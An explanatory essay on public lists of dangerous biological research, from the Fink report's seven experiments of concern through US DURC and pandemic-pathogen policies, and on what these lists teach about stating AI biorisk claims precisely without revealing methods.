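# Public lists of dangerous biological research and what they teach about stating AI risks safely

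## Why is it hard to describe a biological threat both precisely and safely?

Public lists of dangerous biological research name the experiments, pathogens, toxins or equipment that worry a government or an expert body, without explaining how anyone would misuse them. Funding agencies, laboratories and export officials use the lists to decide which projects or shipments need a closer look. The people who write the lists must give enough detail for others to test a warning and act on it, but each added detail may also reach a reader who wants to cause harm. Anyone who makes public claims about artificial intelligence (AI) and biological weapons now faces the same difficulty.

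If an expert warns that a new technology could make a biological attack easier, no event in the next ten years would prove the expert wrong, since "could" is compatible with nothing happening. A regulator who believes the warning still does not know which laboratory to inspect. If the warning included every detail, a competent laboratory could test it by carrying out the steps it describes, but an attacker could carry out the same steps.

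### Dual-use research and information hazards

Much of the biology that worries governments is ordinary work on disease. Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results, methods or products someone could also use to cause harm. Because this category is so broad, officials single out a smaller part of it, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), since replaced, defined DURC as life sciences research that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Scientists who knew the field had to see a non-trivial likelihood of the worrying result, so a result that was technically possible but highly unlikely did not count.

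Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, see no "bright lines" around a set of facts that could only do harm, and expect a wide range of cases in between that call for judgement. Most biological findings add only a little to what is already public, a discovery that looks harmless may turn out to have a harmful use, and an alarming one may prompt work that protects people against it.

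The wider concept comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information which may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. (False information can do harm too, but he sets it aside.) Of the many types he catalogues, three matter for public lists:

- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
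- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs, and the mere demonstration that such a bomb works makes imitation more likely.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent idea or piece of data that is already public.

Attention hazards are the least obvious of these and the most relevant to official lists, which seldom contain anything secret. Bostrom argues that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm for the one that best suits his aims, and that a defender who publishes a careful account of society's worst weaknesses has done part of that search for him. Repeating information can therefore be dangerous even when it is already on the internet. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea are also risky, because an adversary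 who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's typology helps a writer see where the danger in a sentence might lie, but he does not try to establish how common or serious these harms are, which would take other evidence.

The term has since entered US government policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for certain experiments that could have "significant negative societal consequences". Under its definition of that phrase, the effects "could include an information hazard".

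### Six steps of specificity

It helps to divide statements about a biological danger into six levels of specificity. Each level gives useful information to both the policymaker who has to respond and a person with bad intentions.

| Step | What the statement conveys | What a policymaker gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kind of harm | Someone could start an epidemic on purpose | A reason to spend on preparedness, but nothing to regulate | Almost nothing |
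| 2. Class of agent | The danger comes from viruses, say, or from toxins | A basis for choosing between kinds of defence | A somewhat smaller field to search |
| 3. Outcome category | The research would increase transmissibility | A rule that reviewers can apply to a proposal before work starts | A goal, with no route to it |
| 4. Named agent | The statement identifies the pathogen or toxin | A yes-or-no test for licences, inventories and shipments | A pointer, usually to something in any textbook |
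| 5. Report that something was done | A laboratory has achieved the result | Evidence that the danger is real, and a reason to act now | Assurance that an attempt can succeed |
| 6. Method | How the laboratory did it | Little that a rule needs, though specialists can now check the claim | Instructions |

An outcome category is a class of experiments defined by the property they would give a biological agent, whatever the method. Stating a danger by its class, without saying how to bring it about, is categorical naming. It works for a regulator because a reviewer can check whether proposed research would produce the property that defines the category. An agent list, which names the pathogens and toxins a rule covers, is even easier to apply because a laboratory either holds a listed agent or does not.

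In Bostrom's terms, the first four steps mainly pose an attention hazard, though an outcome category could also be an idea hazard if nobody had thought of it before. The fifth step is the case of the working bomb, and data hazards begin at the sixth. A rule-maker therefore has most of the information they need by the fourth step, while most of what an attacker needs comes later. This is the basic reason to think a public list can be both useful and tolerably safe. Historical evidence is needed to determine whether published names and categories have helped attackers.

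The steps are unevenly spaced and do not always come in this order. A list may name agents without outcomes, or outcomes without agents, and a statement that links a named agent to an outcome is more specific than either alone. The hazard also depends on the reader. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, defenders can share easily discovered facts widely, because those attackers already know them or soon will. If the likely attackers are many and unskilled, publicising even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would not have made it themselves.

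The danger of publishing a fact depends on what it adds to public knowledge. A harmful project is like a puzzle. One piece is of little use while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most dangerous to give away. A fact can also become more dangerous over time, as the techniques needed to exploit it get cheaper. A writer therefore has to judge how dangerous a sentence is for a particular readership at a particular date.

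Stopping short of the sixth step has drawbacks, which Lewis and colleagues illustrate with a case from 2013. Researchers reported a new variant of a toxin and kept the key data out of public databases because they had found that existing treatments did not work against it. This limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories did receive samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about treatments. Until then, outsiders could not check the warning, which was specific about the danger but apparently wrong.

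### Two kinds of precision

The scale measures how close a statement comes to describing a method. A statement can also be precise about who could cause the harm, how many people it might hurt, by when, and what the evidence is, all without describing the method.

A trial by the nonprofit Active Site can be described both precisely and safely. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, 153 novices attempted five biology laboratory tasks, some with help from a mid-2025 AI model and some with only the internet. In each group, between 5 and 7% of participants completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Because this account specifies the number and kind of participants, the age of the model and the comparison, a critic can object, for instance, that newer models might do better or that novices are the wrong people to worry about.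 Nobody could learn from it how to perform any of the tasks.

Arithmetic can be just as discreet. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the yearly harm expected from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. The contribution of AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. None of these quantities describes a technique. The working behind them might, however. In their model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues build P up from the chance of getting through each successive stage, and a similar table for biology would show where attackers tend to fail.

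Being precise about the actor and the evidence is mostly harmless, but there are exceptions. It is safe enough to say that a trained biologist could do something an amateur could not, but explaining exactly which skill the amateur lacks may reveal the hardest part of the work. Test questions used as evidence raise a similar problem, because they may contain the information the test was meant to keep from misuse. In both cases, the writer can usually state the result and leave out the details that would teach someone how to do harm.

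### The complaint about AI claims, and the reply

Critics have long complained that public claims about AI and biological weapons are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise threat models (accounts of how an AI model would add to the risk of physical harm) and for experiments with clear controls. Several generations of models later, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) finds that developers and policymakers still have no clear and consistently applied boundaries around the capabilities that create the greatest risk. Anterola and colleagues add that AI companies often use internal, proprietary tests to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which makes the answer hard for outsiders to verify.

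A commenter on the forum post *Propaganda or science* remarked that the public case for catastrophic biological risk did not seem very strong because of concern about information hazards, meaning information that could help someone do harm. A biologist agreed, adding that there were very good reasons not to publish the specifics. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The problem is worst for studies of uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without it. Researchers therefore often test harmless stand-in tasks, and governments classify much of the relevant data.

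This reply is a good reason to keep methods secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold anything else. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight AI companies had published and found that the reports often left out facts with no evident use to an attacker. In one trial Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set its danger threshold at five times a baseline score of 25%, which taken literally is 125%. The company's report did not give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is probably valid, but note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little.

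Some of the vagueness comes from ignorance. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical minimum threshold for biological risk and concluded that the available evidence was too thin to support one. Transformer quotes a researcher who counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, and reports that Anthropic attributes its limited understanding of who the attackers might be partly to restricted access to information. An outside reader cannot tell whether a given claim is vague because the evidence is weak or because strong evidence is being kept secret.

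In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard meant to let developers be precise without publishing hazardous details. Its criteria include whether a developer's report states which test results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and what would show its conclusions to be false, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. If a detail is hazardous, the developer leaves it out of the public report, gives it to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement. Readers then have to trust the third party, but they don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

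### Four precedents

Biologists and governments were working on this problem well before it arose in AI, and four of their solutions are public. The Fink report, which a committee of the US National Research Council published in 2004, named seven classes of "experiments of concern". Beginning in 2012, US policies on dual-use research made similar categories into conditions on federally funded work. In July 2026, the US Government replaced those policies with one that keeps seven outcomes and drops the agent list. The select agent list names the pathogens and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law regulates because they threaten health or agriculture. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls, publishes lists of materials and equipment that a country could use to make chemical or biological weapons.

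## What did the Fink report's seven experiments of concern name, and what did they leave out?

*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council report, is known in biosecurity as the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, the geneticist who chaired the committee that wrote it. The Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, chose committee members with backgrounds in molecular biology, virology, medicine, laboratory safety, law, bioethics and defence policy.

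The committee worked in the aftermath of the anthrax letters, posted in the United States shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* recounts, officials said that the attacker was most likely a US-based microbiologist, which raised doubts about whether the public could trust scientists. Congress was also spending far more on defence against biological attack, including $1.5 billion in the 2003 budget for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The committee expected the new money to produce more experiments that someone could misuse, because research on defences tends to pose the hardest dual-use problems.

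The Council asked the committee to review how US institutions oversaw research on pathogens, to judge whether the existing rules could prevent destructive uses of biotechnology, and to recommend changes that would still allow legitimate research. Its request did not mention control of information, but the committee took that up too, partly because the White House had announced shortly before the first meeting that it had a renewed interest in restricting "sensitive but unclassified" research.

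Some members said the committee also acted to keep the government from imposing tighter limits on researchers' freedom, Miller reports in *Scientists Brave New Bioterrorism World*. That motive does not make the committee's reasoning wrong, but it is relevant wherever the committee preferred a light rule to a strict one.

### Why the committee chose classes of experiment

US law already controlled who could hold the most dangerous pathogens, and safety rules protected laboratory workers and their surroundings. But no national or international body had the authority to ask, before an experiment began, whether the risk of misuse outweighed the benefits. The National Research Council committee saw two ways advanced research could contribute to a catastrophe. Someone could steal or divert a dangerous agent, or use research results and techniques to create a new one. While existing law dealt mainly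 with theft, the committee designed its seven classes of experiments to address the second risk.

A ban would have needed a line between acceptable and unacceptable research, and the committee doubted that anyone could draw one. In the report's opening chapter, it argued that the distinction cannot be "stated in categorical terms", since the same techniques serve medicine and weapons. The seven categories the report goes on to propose only identify experiments that need discussion, and leave the decision to people who know the science.

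Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist who served on the committee, explained this in June 2005 at the first meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal body that grew out of the committee's recommendations. He complained that people had misread the list as a set of experiments nobody should do (NSABB 2005, transcript). He described it as a filter for a very large field, and put the committee's question as "Which rocks would you look under?"

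The approach had a precedent in the guidelines NIH issued in 1976, a year after scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of moving DNA between species. By the time of the Fink report, about 400 institutions had local biosafety committees registered under those guidelines. According to Atlas, the original guidelines singled out experiments that would make a microbe resistant to a useful drug. The Fink committee extended the idea to vaccines and then to other properties.

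Similar categories were already in print. The National Research Council report cites Nixdorff and Bender, who had listed four contentious changes to microbes: antibiotic resistance, altered antigens (the features by which an immune system recognises a microbe), greater stability in the environment, and the transfer of disease-causing properties. They observed that research laboratories made all four kinds of change every day. Banning this work would have stopped much of the research on infectious disease. The overlap also suggests that the committee revealed little by publishing its own classes, since any reader of the earlier list could have anticipated several of them.

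### Seven results, and almost no techniques

The committee's experiments of concern were those that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a disease agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, meaning more able to cause serious disease, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. change a pathogen's host range, which is the set of species it can infect;
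6. help an agent escape diagnosis or detection;
7. make it possible to use a biological agent or toxin as a weapon.

On the six-step scale, these are outcome categories. An experiment that would increase transmissibility belongs on the list whether the laboratory uses an old technique or one invented after 2004. The categories therefore stay useful as technology changes, and researchers can't avoid review by switching methods.

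One weakness of outcome categories is that the reviewer must predict a result. Scientists often run an experiment because they don't know what will happen, and some results surprise them, as in an Australian mousepox experiment that the committee discussed. Categories defined by technique would be easier to apply, since researchers know which techniques they plan to use. But they would cover a lot of harmless work, and a list of worrying techniques would be much closer to a set of instructions.

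The classes also set no minimum level of risk. Any increase in transmissibility counts, however small, as does any change in host range, even one that makes a pathogen less of a threat to people. This is tolerable in a list that only prompts discussion, but it would be a serious fault in a rule that banned experiments or withheld funding.

Most of the classes describe a change in a microbe, but two do not fit this pattern well. The vaccine class covers work that "would demonstrate how" to defeat a vaccine, so it could apply to researchers who only publish the knowledge and never make a resistant pathogen. The weaponisation class leaves reviewers the most to interpret. It is the only one defined by a purpose rather than a property, and the committee had to explain the term in a note. The note deals mostly with making agents easier to spread, but it also includes creating disease-causing viruses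 in the laboratory, which need not give a virus any new property.

### Examples more specific than the classes

The committee added a line or two of illustration to each class. Some of this text only clarifies the scope, such as by saying that the vaccine class covers both animal and human vaccines. But in four of the seven classes, an example links the result to a named pathogen, and a few illustrations mention a particular kind of modification or technique.

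The examples therefore reveal more than the classes they illustrate. Each class describes a goal that could apply to thousands of microbes, but a reader of an example learns that experts worry about one particular combination of goal and microbe, which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The examples probably added little danger, because the named pathogens were already notorious and a one-sentence illustration gives far less detail than a protocol.

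Including examples made sense because most of the local reviewers had never thought about weapons, and the committee noted that few biologists had any experience with the subject. "More virulent" is an abstract phrase, but a reviewer who has seen one experiment that clearly qualifies can compare other proposals with it.

But reviewers can get most of this help without a named pathogen. *Module 1.0*, teaching material from the Federation of American Scientists, reduces the seven classes to a few words each and drops the examples, but a reader can still tell what kind of experiment each phrase covers. Another substitute is to define the terms, as the NSABB later did. Its 2006 draft has fifteen notes that explain expressions such as "transmissibility" and "host range" in general language. Definitions help reviewers apply a class more precisely and add very little for an attacker, since they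 explain what a word means without pointing to a promising combination.

### What the committee included and what it left out

The National Research Council committee said it chose these experiments partly because they were feasible with existing knowledge or with advances it could foresee in the near future. Some resembled natural genetic changes that had led to pandemics, and others had been part of past biological weapons programmes. The committee also said that some could cause great damage while doing little to improve defences or human health. It tried to avoid improbable scenarios because biology was changing too fast to predict its dangers far into the future.

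These reasons are useful because they make the list easier to criticise. A sceptic who finds a class fanciful can check whether nature or a weapons programme has ever produced the result. This test is weaker for a class based only on an advance the committee foresaw, because the report gives no dates or probabilities for its expectations.

Atlas told the NSABB that the committee members had disagreed. Some thought there was nothing to look for, while others made alarming forecasts about what people might do with knowledge of human and microbial genomes. The committee rejected the forecasts as premature. It foresaw that someone might one day use biology to act directly on people's moods or behaviour, but left this off the list for the time being and concentrated on microbes as weapons. The published report explains that self-replicating agents and their products posed the most imminent biological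 threat, and predicts that the list will have to grow.

Atlas said that leaving out the names of agents was "a conscious decision". He called the classes "process rather than organism based", meaning that they describe kinds of experiment. Another speaker at the meeting, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, gave a reason to be wary of sorting microbes into weapons and non-weapons. How much harm a microbe does depends on the host as well as the microbe. Baker's yeast, which any supermarket sells, has caused disease in a person with AIDS. A list of organisms can therefore draw a sharp line only by ignoring the host.

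Because of this choice, the classes have little to do with unaltered pathogens. Stealing a dangerous microbe from a freezer, for example, is not an experiment of concern. The committee left that danger to the select agent rules, and warned that even those could not keep every agent away from a knowledgeable person. It also conceded that naming its concerns would not stop a determined individual.

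One omission was an oversight. Atlas told the board that the committee had pictured a scientist doing an experiment in a laboratory and had not considered someone working out at a desk, mathematically or otherwise, where society is most vulnerable. A study of that kind was in the news the week of the meeting. It might help an adversary a good deal, but none of the seven classes would cover it because it doesn't change any property of a microbe. The classes look comprehensive because they cover so many of the things a microbe can do, but research could contribute to an attack in other ways.

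The list also omits who might misuse a result, how likely they are to succeed and how many people they might harm. This suits a screening tool, since a biosafety committee can judge whether a project would change a pathogen's host range far more easily than it can judge strangers' intentions. The Fink committee claimed that such experiments were plausible and deserved discussion, but it did not estimate the chance that any of them would lead to an attack, so the seven classes are not findings about risk.

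### Why the committee refused a "sensitive but unclassified" category

The committee named seven kinds of worrying experiment but did not recommend that the government restrict their results. It was adamant that nobody should treat the seven classes as a definition of "sensitive but unclassified" information, the label officials already used for material that the government wants to control but has not formally made secret.

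The Fink report preferred the Reagan administration's 1985 principle that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use formal classification where national security requires control. Scientists then know whether they can publish a result, because it is either classified or unrestricted. With a category in between, they would have to guess whether an official might later object to their work.

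The committee weighed the risk that a journal might inadvertently publish something dangerous against the risk that "inevitably general and vague categories" would chill research and keep scientists away from defensive work the country needed. It judged the second risk to be significantly greater "at present".

The seven classes are general and vague as well, but vagueness does much less damage when a category leads to a discussion than when it leads to restrictions on publication. An error that leads to a discussion takes up some of the reviewers' time, while the threat of restrictions gives scientists a reason to avoid anything that might fall within the category.

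The committee offered no measurement of either risk, and one would have been hard to get because experiments that scientists decided not to do are difficult to count. Many of its members also came from the profession that would have faced the restrictions. Its conclusion is best treated as informed opinion about the conditions of 2004, which is roughly how the committee presented it.

The committee also acknowledged that open publication could be dangerous. Cutting the methods section from an article would break the norm that other scientists must be able to challenge a result, but leaving it in might give important information to a weapons programme or a terrorist group. The committee left these decisions to scientists and journal editors. It put more weight on early review, because researchers may already have described their work to colleagues and at conferences by the time a manuscript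 reaches a journal.

### Short public classes and longer guidelines

The seven classes were only the upper level of the system that the committee designed. At the lower level, reviewers would have "a more detailed set of guidelines", in the words of the National Research Council report. The process would have worked as follows:

1. A researcher filling in the usual form for the local biosafety committee would state whether, in her judgement, the project belonged to one of the seven classes.
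2. The local committee would weigh the project's benefits against its dangers. It would let most projects go ahead or mark them for further consideration, and would occasionally refuse one that existing rules already prohibited.
3. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the NIH body that already advised on genetic engineering, would consider the difficult cases. It could approve a project, recommend changes to it or recommend against it, and the director of NIH might also take part in the decision.

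The same advisory committee would have written the detailed guidelines, starting from the seven classes and revising the text as it learned from real cases. A national advisory board would have reviewed the classes themselves from time to time.

This arrangement keeps the classes of experiments stable and leaves the exact details to separate guidance. A briefly stated class is easy to remember and teach, and scientists in other countries can adopt it without copying US procedure. The guidance can be longer and more technical, and its writers can correct it without reopening the argument about what is dangerous.

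The two levels differed in detail, but both were to be public. The Fink committee expected the advisory committee to publish its revised guidelines in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and wanted the new advisory board to be broadly transparent, with some closed deliberations. The Fink committee therefore did not solve the problem of what to do when guidance that reviewers need would also help an attacker. It left such cases to the judgement of reviewers who could discuss a particular project in private.

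The guidelines did not take this form, and the NSABB was given the task of refining the classes. Atlas told its members that the committee had deliberately left the classes coarse, hoping the board would provide the guidance scientists needed.

### The NSABB's revision and its threshold test

A working group set out the new version in the NSABB's *Draft Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern* (2006). The board adopted the criteria almost unchanged in June 2007, as part of a proposed oversight framework that also contained advice on communicating results. The criteria again had seven categories, but the board had rearranged them and widened some.

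| NSABB category: research that would... | Change from the Fink report |
|---|---|
| Enhance the harmful consequences of an agent or toxin | Replaces virulence with a broader result |
| Disrupt immunity or the effectiveness of an immunisation, without clinical or agricultural justification | Extends the vaccine class to all forms of immunity and exempts justified work |
| Make an agent or toxin resistant to useful prevention or treatment, or help it evade detection | Merges two classes and covers more kinds of treatment |
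| Increase the stability or transmissibility of an agent or toxin, or the ability to disseminate it | Absorbs much of the weaponisation class |
| Alter an agent's host range or tropism (the tissues or cells it affects) | Names tropism in the category itself |
| Enhance the susceptibility of a host population | New: the change is in the people, animals or plants at risk |
| Generate a novel agent or toxin, or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct agent | Gives the creation of agents a category of its own |

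The word "weaponisation" is gone, and with it the only class that named a purpose. The named pathogens are gone too. The exemption for justified work on immunity is a sensible fix, because doctors deliberately suppress transplant patients' immune systems, and without the exemption the category would have covered research on how to do that better.

Under the Fink committee's scheme, a project that fell into one of the classes went to review for that reason alone. The NSABB's more important change was to add a separate threshold for dual-use research of concern, which it defined as research that, "based on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge ..." that others could directly misapply to pose a threat.

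- **"Based on current understanding"** ties the judgement to what scientists know at the time. A reviewer isn't at fault if a later discovery makes a harmless result dangerous, but an old clearance may need another look.
- **"Reasonably anticipated"** asks for foresight without demanding certainty. A merely conceivable result is not enough. The draft expects reviewers to use scientific expertise and sound judgement about how probable or foreseeable misuse is.
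- **"Knowledge, products, or technologies"** means that a published finding can qualify as well as a microbe in a test tube. This wording has room for the desk studies that the Fink committee overlooked, although the seven categories give a reviewer little help in spotting them.
- **"Directly misapplied"** concerns the distance between the research and the harm. Almost any discovery about disease might contribute to a weapon after years of further work, and a test that counted such remote contributions would cover most of biology. The US policy of 2024 later made the idea more exact by limiting how much modification the misuse could require.
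- **"By others"** makes the researcher's good intentions irrelevant. The concern is that somebody else might take over legitimate work, which Atlas distinguished from the older worry about weapons laboratories disguised as vaccine factories.
- **The threat** must be to public health, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel, meaning equipment and supplies. The draft adds that the misuse must have "sufficient scope" to threaten national security, which excludes a result that could harm only a few people.

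Each category describes a kind of result, while the test is how close that result is to causing serious harm. Suppose a team alters a human virus so that it can infect laboratory mice, in order to try out a drug. The project falls into one of the categories because it changes the virus's host range. But it is not research of concern if using the altered virus or the findings to threaten the public would take a great deal more work. Research outside the categories can also be of concern, since according to the draft, the listed areas are not the only ones that reviewers should consider carefully.

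This wording removes much of the overreach in the Fink classes, which covered even the smallest change in a listed property. But reviewers must now interpret "directly", "reasonably" and "sufficient", which have no numbers attached, and two competent reviewers could accept every fact about a project and still disagree about whether it passes. The board could have set a numerical limit, but the same limit would have had to suit crop diseases, human viruses and toxins, and reviewers would have had to estimate the effect of experiments that no one had yet done. The board instead chose wording that experts could apply to all three.

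The NSABB (2009) used the definition at an international roundtable it planned with the World Health Organization, and the US government wrote a version into its 2012 policy on federally funded research.

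## How did US policy turn the categories into rules, and why did it drop its agent list?

The NSABB's seven categories applied to any microbe or toxin. The US government adopted a version of them on 29 March 2012 but limited its policy to research on 15 listed agents and toxins. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the policy had federal agencies regularly review the research they funded or carried out, partly to reduce risks and partly to gather information for a later policy.

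A companion policy gave research institutions a share of the work. The US Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) took effect in September 2015. It covered any US institution that received federal money for life sciences research and worked with a listed agent, even if the government had not paid for the project in question. A review had four steps:

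1. The lead researcher told the institution's review committee as soon as a project involved one of the 15 agents.
2. The committee decided whether the project produced, aimed to produce or could be reasonably anticipated to produce one of the seven outcomes. If it did none of these, the review ended there.
3. If the project could produce a listed outcome, the committee assessed the risk of misuse and decided whether the project met the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC). It notified the funding agency within 30 days, whichever way it decided.
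4. For a project that met the definition, the committee weighed the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The work could not go ahead until the agency approved the plan.

The DURC label was not a ban. The government stated that, as a general matter, researchers could still do such work and publish it.

### A grid of 105 cells

The first two steps amount to placing a project on a grid. The 15 agents are the rows and the seven outcomes are the columns, which makes 105 cells. A project that falls in a cell goes on to the risk assessment, and a project that falls in none does not. (Some cells stay empty. The last column, for example, concerns the re-creation of eradicated or extinct agents, and only a few of the 15 fit that description.)

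Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether one of the listed bacteria could become resistant to a new antibiotic, so that doctors do not come to rely on a drug that will soon fail. The team expects the work to produce some resistant bacteria. The project therefore falls in the cell where the bacterium's row meets the column for resistance to treatment, and the committee must assess it. If the older drugs would still cure an infection, the committee may well decide that the project is not DURC and simply report this to the agency. If the resistant strain would leave doctors without a good treatment, the committee is likely to want a plan.

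A second laboratory works with an animal virus that is not on the list. It expects its experiment to produce a strain that can infect a new species. The experiment clearly fits the category of altered host range, but because the virus is not listed, the committee has no duty to review the project, even if the new host is human.

The 2012 policy's list of 15 agents included no coronavirus, although a coronavirus had caused the SARS epidemic nine years earlier. Institutions could choose to review more research than the policy required.

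A laboratory can find a project's row in the grid by checking its inventory for the listed agents. To find the column, somebody has to predict the result of the experiment, and this reliance on prediction was the weakness of the Fink committee's classes. The agent list did not make the prediction easier, but it greatly reduced the number of projects that needed one.

### Why the government kept the list in 2014

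The government had considered a wider rule. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments in 2013 and reported them in its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). Of 18 comments on whether to widen the scope, 11 favoured the proposed scope or a narrower one and seven favoured expansion. Eight warned that a wider scope would harm research. One institution expected no extra burden; it already reviewed all its genetic engineering and all its work at the second-highest level of laboratory containment.

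One commenter proposed dropping the agent list and reviewing all research that could produce any of the seven outcomes. This is close to what the government did in 2026.

In 2014, officials kept the list of 15 agents because this kind of review would be new to many institutions. They also excluded certain weakened strains of those agents, and promised to reconsider the scope once institutions had some experience with the policy. The short list was a starting point, and nobody claimed that it covered all potentially dangerous research.

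### The 2017 framework defined pathogens by what they could do

The first US rule of this kind without a general agent list came three years later. In October 2014, the government had announced a pause in funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger properties. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause because HHS had finished developing a new review process, called "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO).

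The HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that meets two conditions:

- it is likely to be highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people;
- it is likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death.

An *enhanced* potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Pathogens found in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are. HHS also exempted changes made during disease surveillance or vaccine production.

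Under this definition, the starting microbe does not matter. The second laboratory's animal virus would come under review if the new strain were likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill. The framework replaced a 2013 HHS document that covered only one kind of bird flu research, so in this area the department moved from one named virus to a general description within five years.

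P3CO also changed the timing and possible consequences of review. A panel with members from science, security, law, ethics and other fields examined a proposal before the agency decided whether to fund it. The panel applied eight criteria. Among other things, the science had to be sound, the benefits had to justify the risks, no safer method could answer the question equally well, and the work had to be ethically justifiable. The panel would advise against funding a proposal that failed any of the eight. P3CO kept the seven DURC outcomes as features that called for "extra care" once a proposal had reached the panel.

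However, a microbe had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent to meet the definition, and much worrying research did not involve both. From 2017, US policy therefore applied a broad set of outcomes to a few named agents and this narrow definition to any pathogen.

### The case against the list

In 2022 the government asked the NSABB to evaluate both systems. Two NSABB working groups published their conclusions in a draft of *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023), which the full board modified before issuing the final version that March. The working groups credited the DURC policies with setting up a shared system of federal and local review, but found that the policies' scope limited this success to a small fraction of life sciences research. They described the list-based approach as "inherently less adaptive" than other possible approaches.

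The working groups recommended that institutions review research on any human, animal or plant pathogen, toxin or agent if it could reasonably be anticipated to produce one of the seven outcomes. They knew the extra reviews would take time. Some institutions had already chosen to review all their pathogen work, and the added burden depended on how much of that work an institution did. For P3CO, the groups proposed replacing "highly" with "moderately or highly" and ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work.

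*Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists* cites a 2009 survey in which more than two-thirds of the life scientists who said their own work had dual-use potential would have fallen outside a policy limited to listed pathogens. The list was therefore a poor match for the scientists' own sense of risk, but this does not mean it missed two-thirds of the dangerous research, because dual-use potential is a much lower bar than DURC and the scientists were judging themselves. The commentary also suggests that policymakers often choose lists of organisms because lists are familiar, without asking whether they suit the purpose.

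### The 2024 policy had a longer list and a category without one

The US Government combined the two systems in a policy issued on 6 May 2024, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The policy did not go as far as the NSABB's working groups had suggested.

Category 1 kept the old grid but enlarged it. It covered every agent on the select agent list, the pathogens in NIH's highest risk group, most of those in the next group down, and certain agents without an assigned risk group that laboratories should handle at high containment. The CITI Program's *New DURC Policy* (2025), an article from a company that trains researchers in compliance, puts the total at 91 agents and toxins, up from 15. Since Category 1 had nine outcomes, the grid grew from 105 cells to 819.

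Most of those agents came from lists that other officials maintained for other purposes. Using these lists meant policymakers didn't have to argue about each microbe, and the policy's scope could change when a source list changed. But a list that groups pathogens by how safely people can handle them in a laboratory does not necessarily identify the ones easiest to misuse.

As before, a project in the grid also had to meet the definition of DURC, which had changed slightly. The working groups had wanted to remove "directly misapplied" because it might exclude research whose danger was accidental. The government kept misuse in the definition but replaced "directly" with the limit on modification. It also removed "broad" from "broad potential consequences".

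Category 2 had no fixed agent list. It concerned the pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), which a project would have to satisfy three conditions to produce:

- The result is a pathogen with pandemic potential, meaning that it is likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people and would likely cause moderate to severe disease or death.
- It comes from an experiment that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, or that makes people's existing immunity to it less effective.
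- It may, as a result, pose a significant threat to public health, the working of health systems or national security.

The definition applied "regardless of its progenitor agent", so a project could qualify even if it began with a microbe that posed no pandemic threat. It still excluded unaltered pathogens from nature. It lowered P3CO's severity requirement from high to moderate and added the loss of immunity as a third way to qualify. Category 2 also covered work with an eradicated or extinct pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

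A research institution and its funding agency could handle a Category 1 project themselves, while a Category 2 project also needed review by the agency's parent department. A project that met both definitions counted as Category 2.

Under this combination, the invented project on the listed bacterium stayed in the grid, under the outcome for resistance to treatment. The invented project on the animal virus could now come under review if the virus was on the longer list or if the altered strain qualified as a PEPP. Otherwise, the mandatory rule did not cover it.

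### Did the 2025 executive order rescind the 2024 policy?

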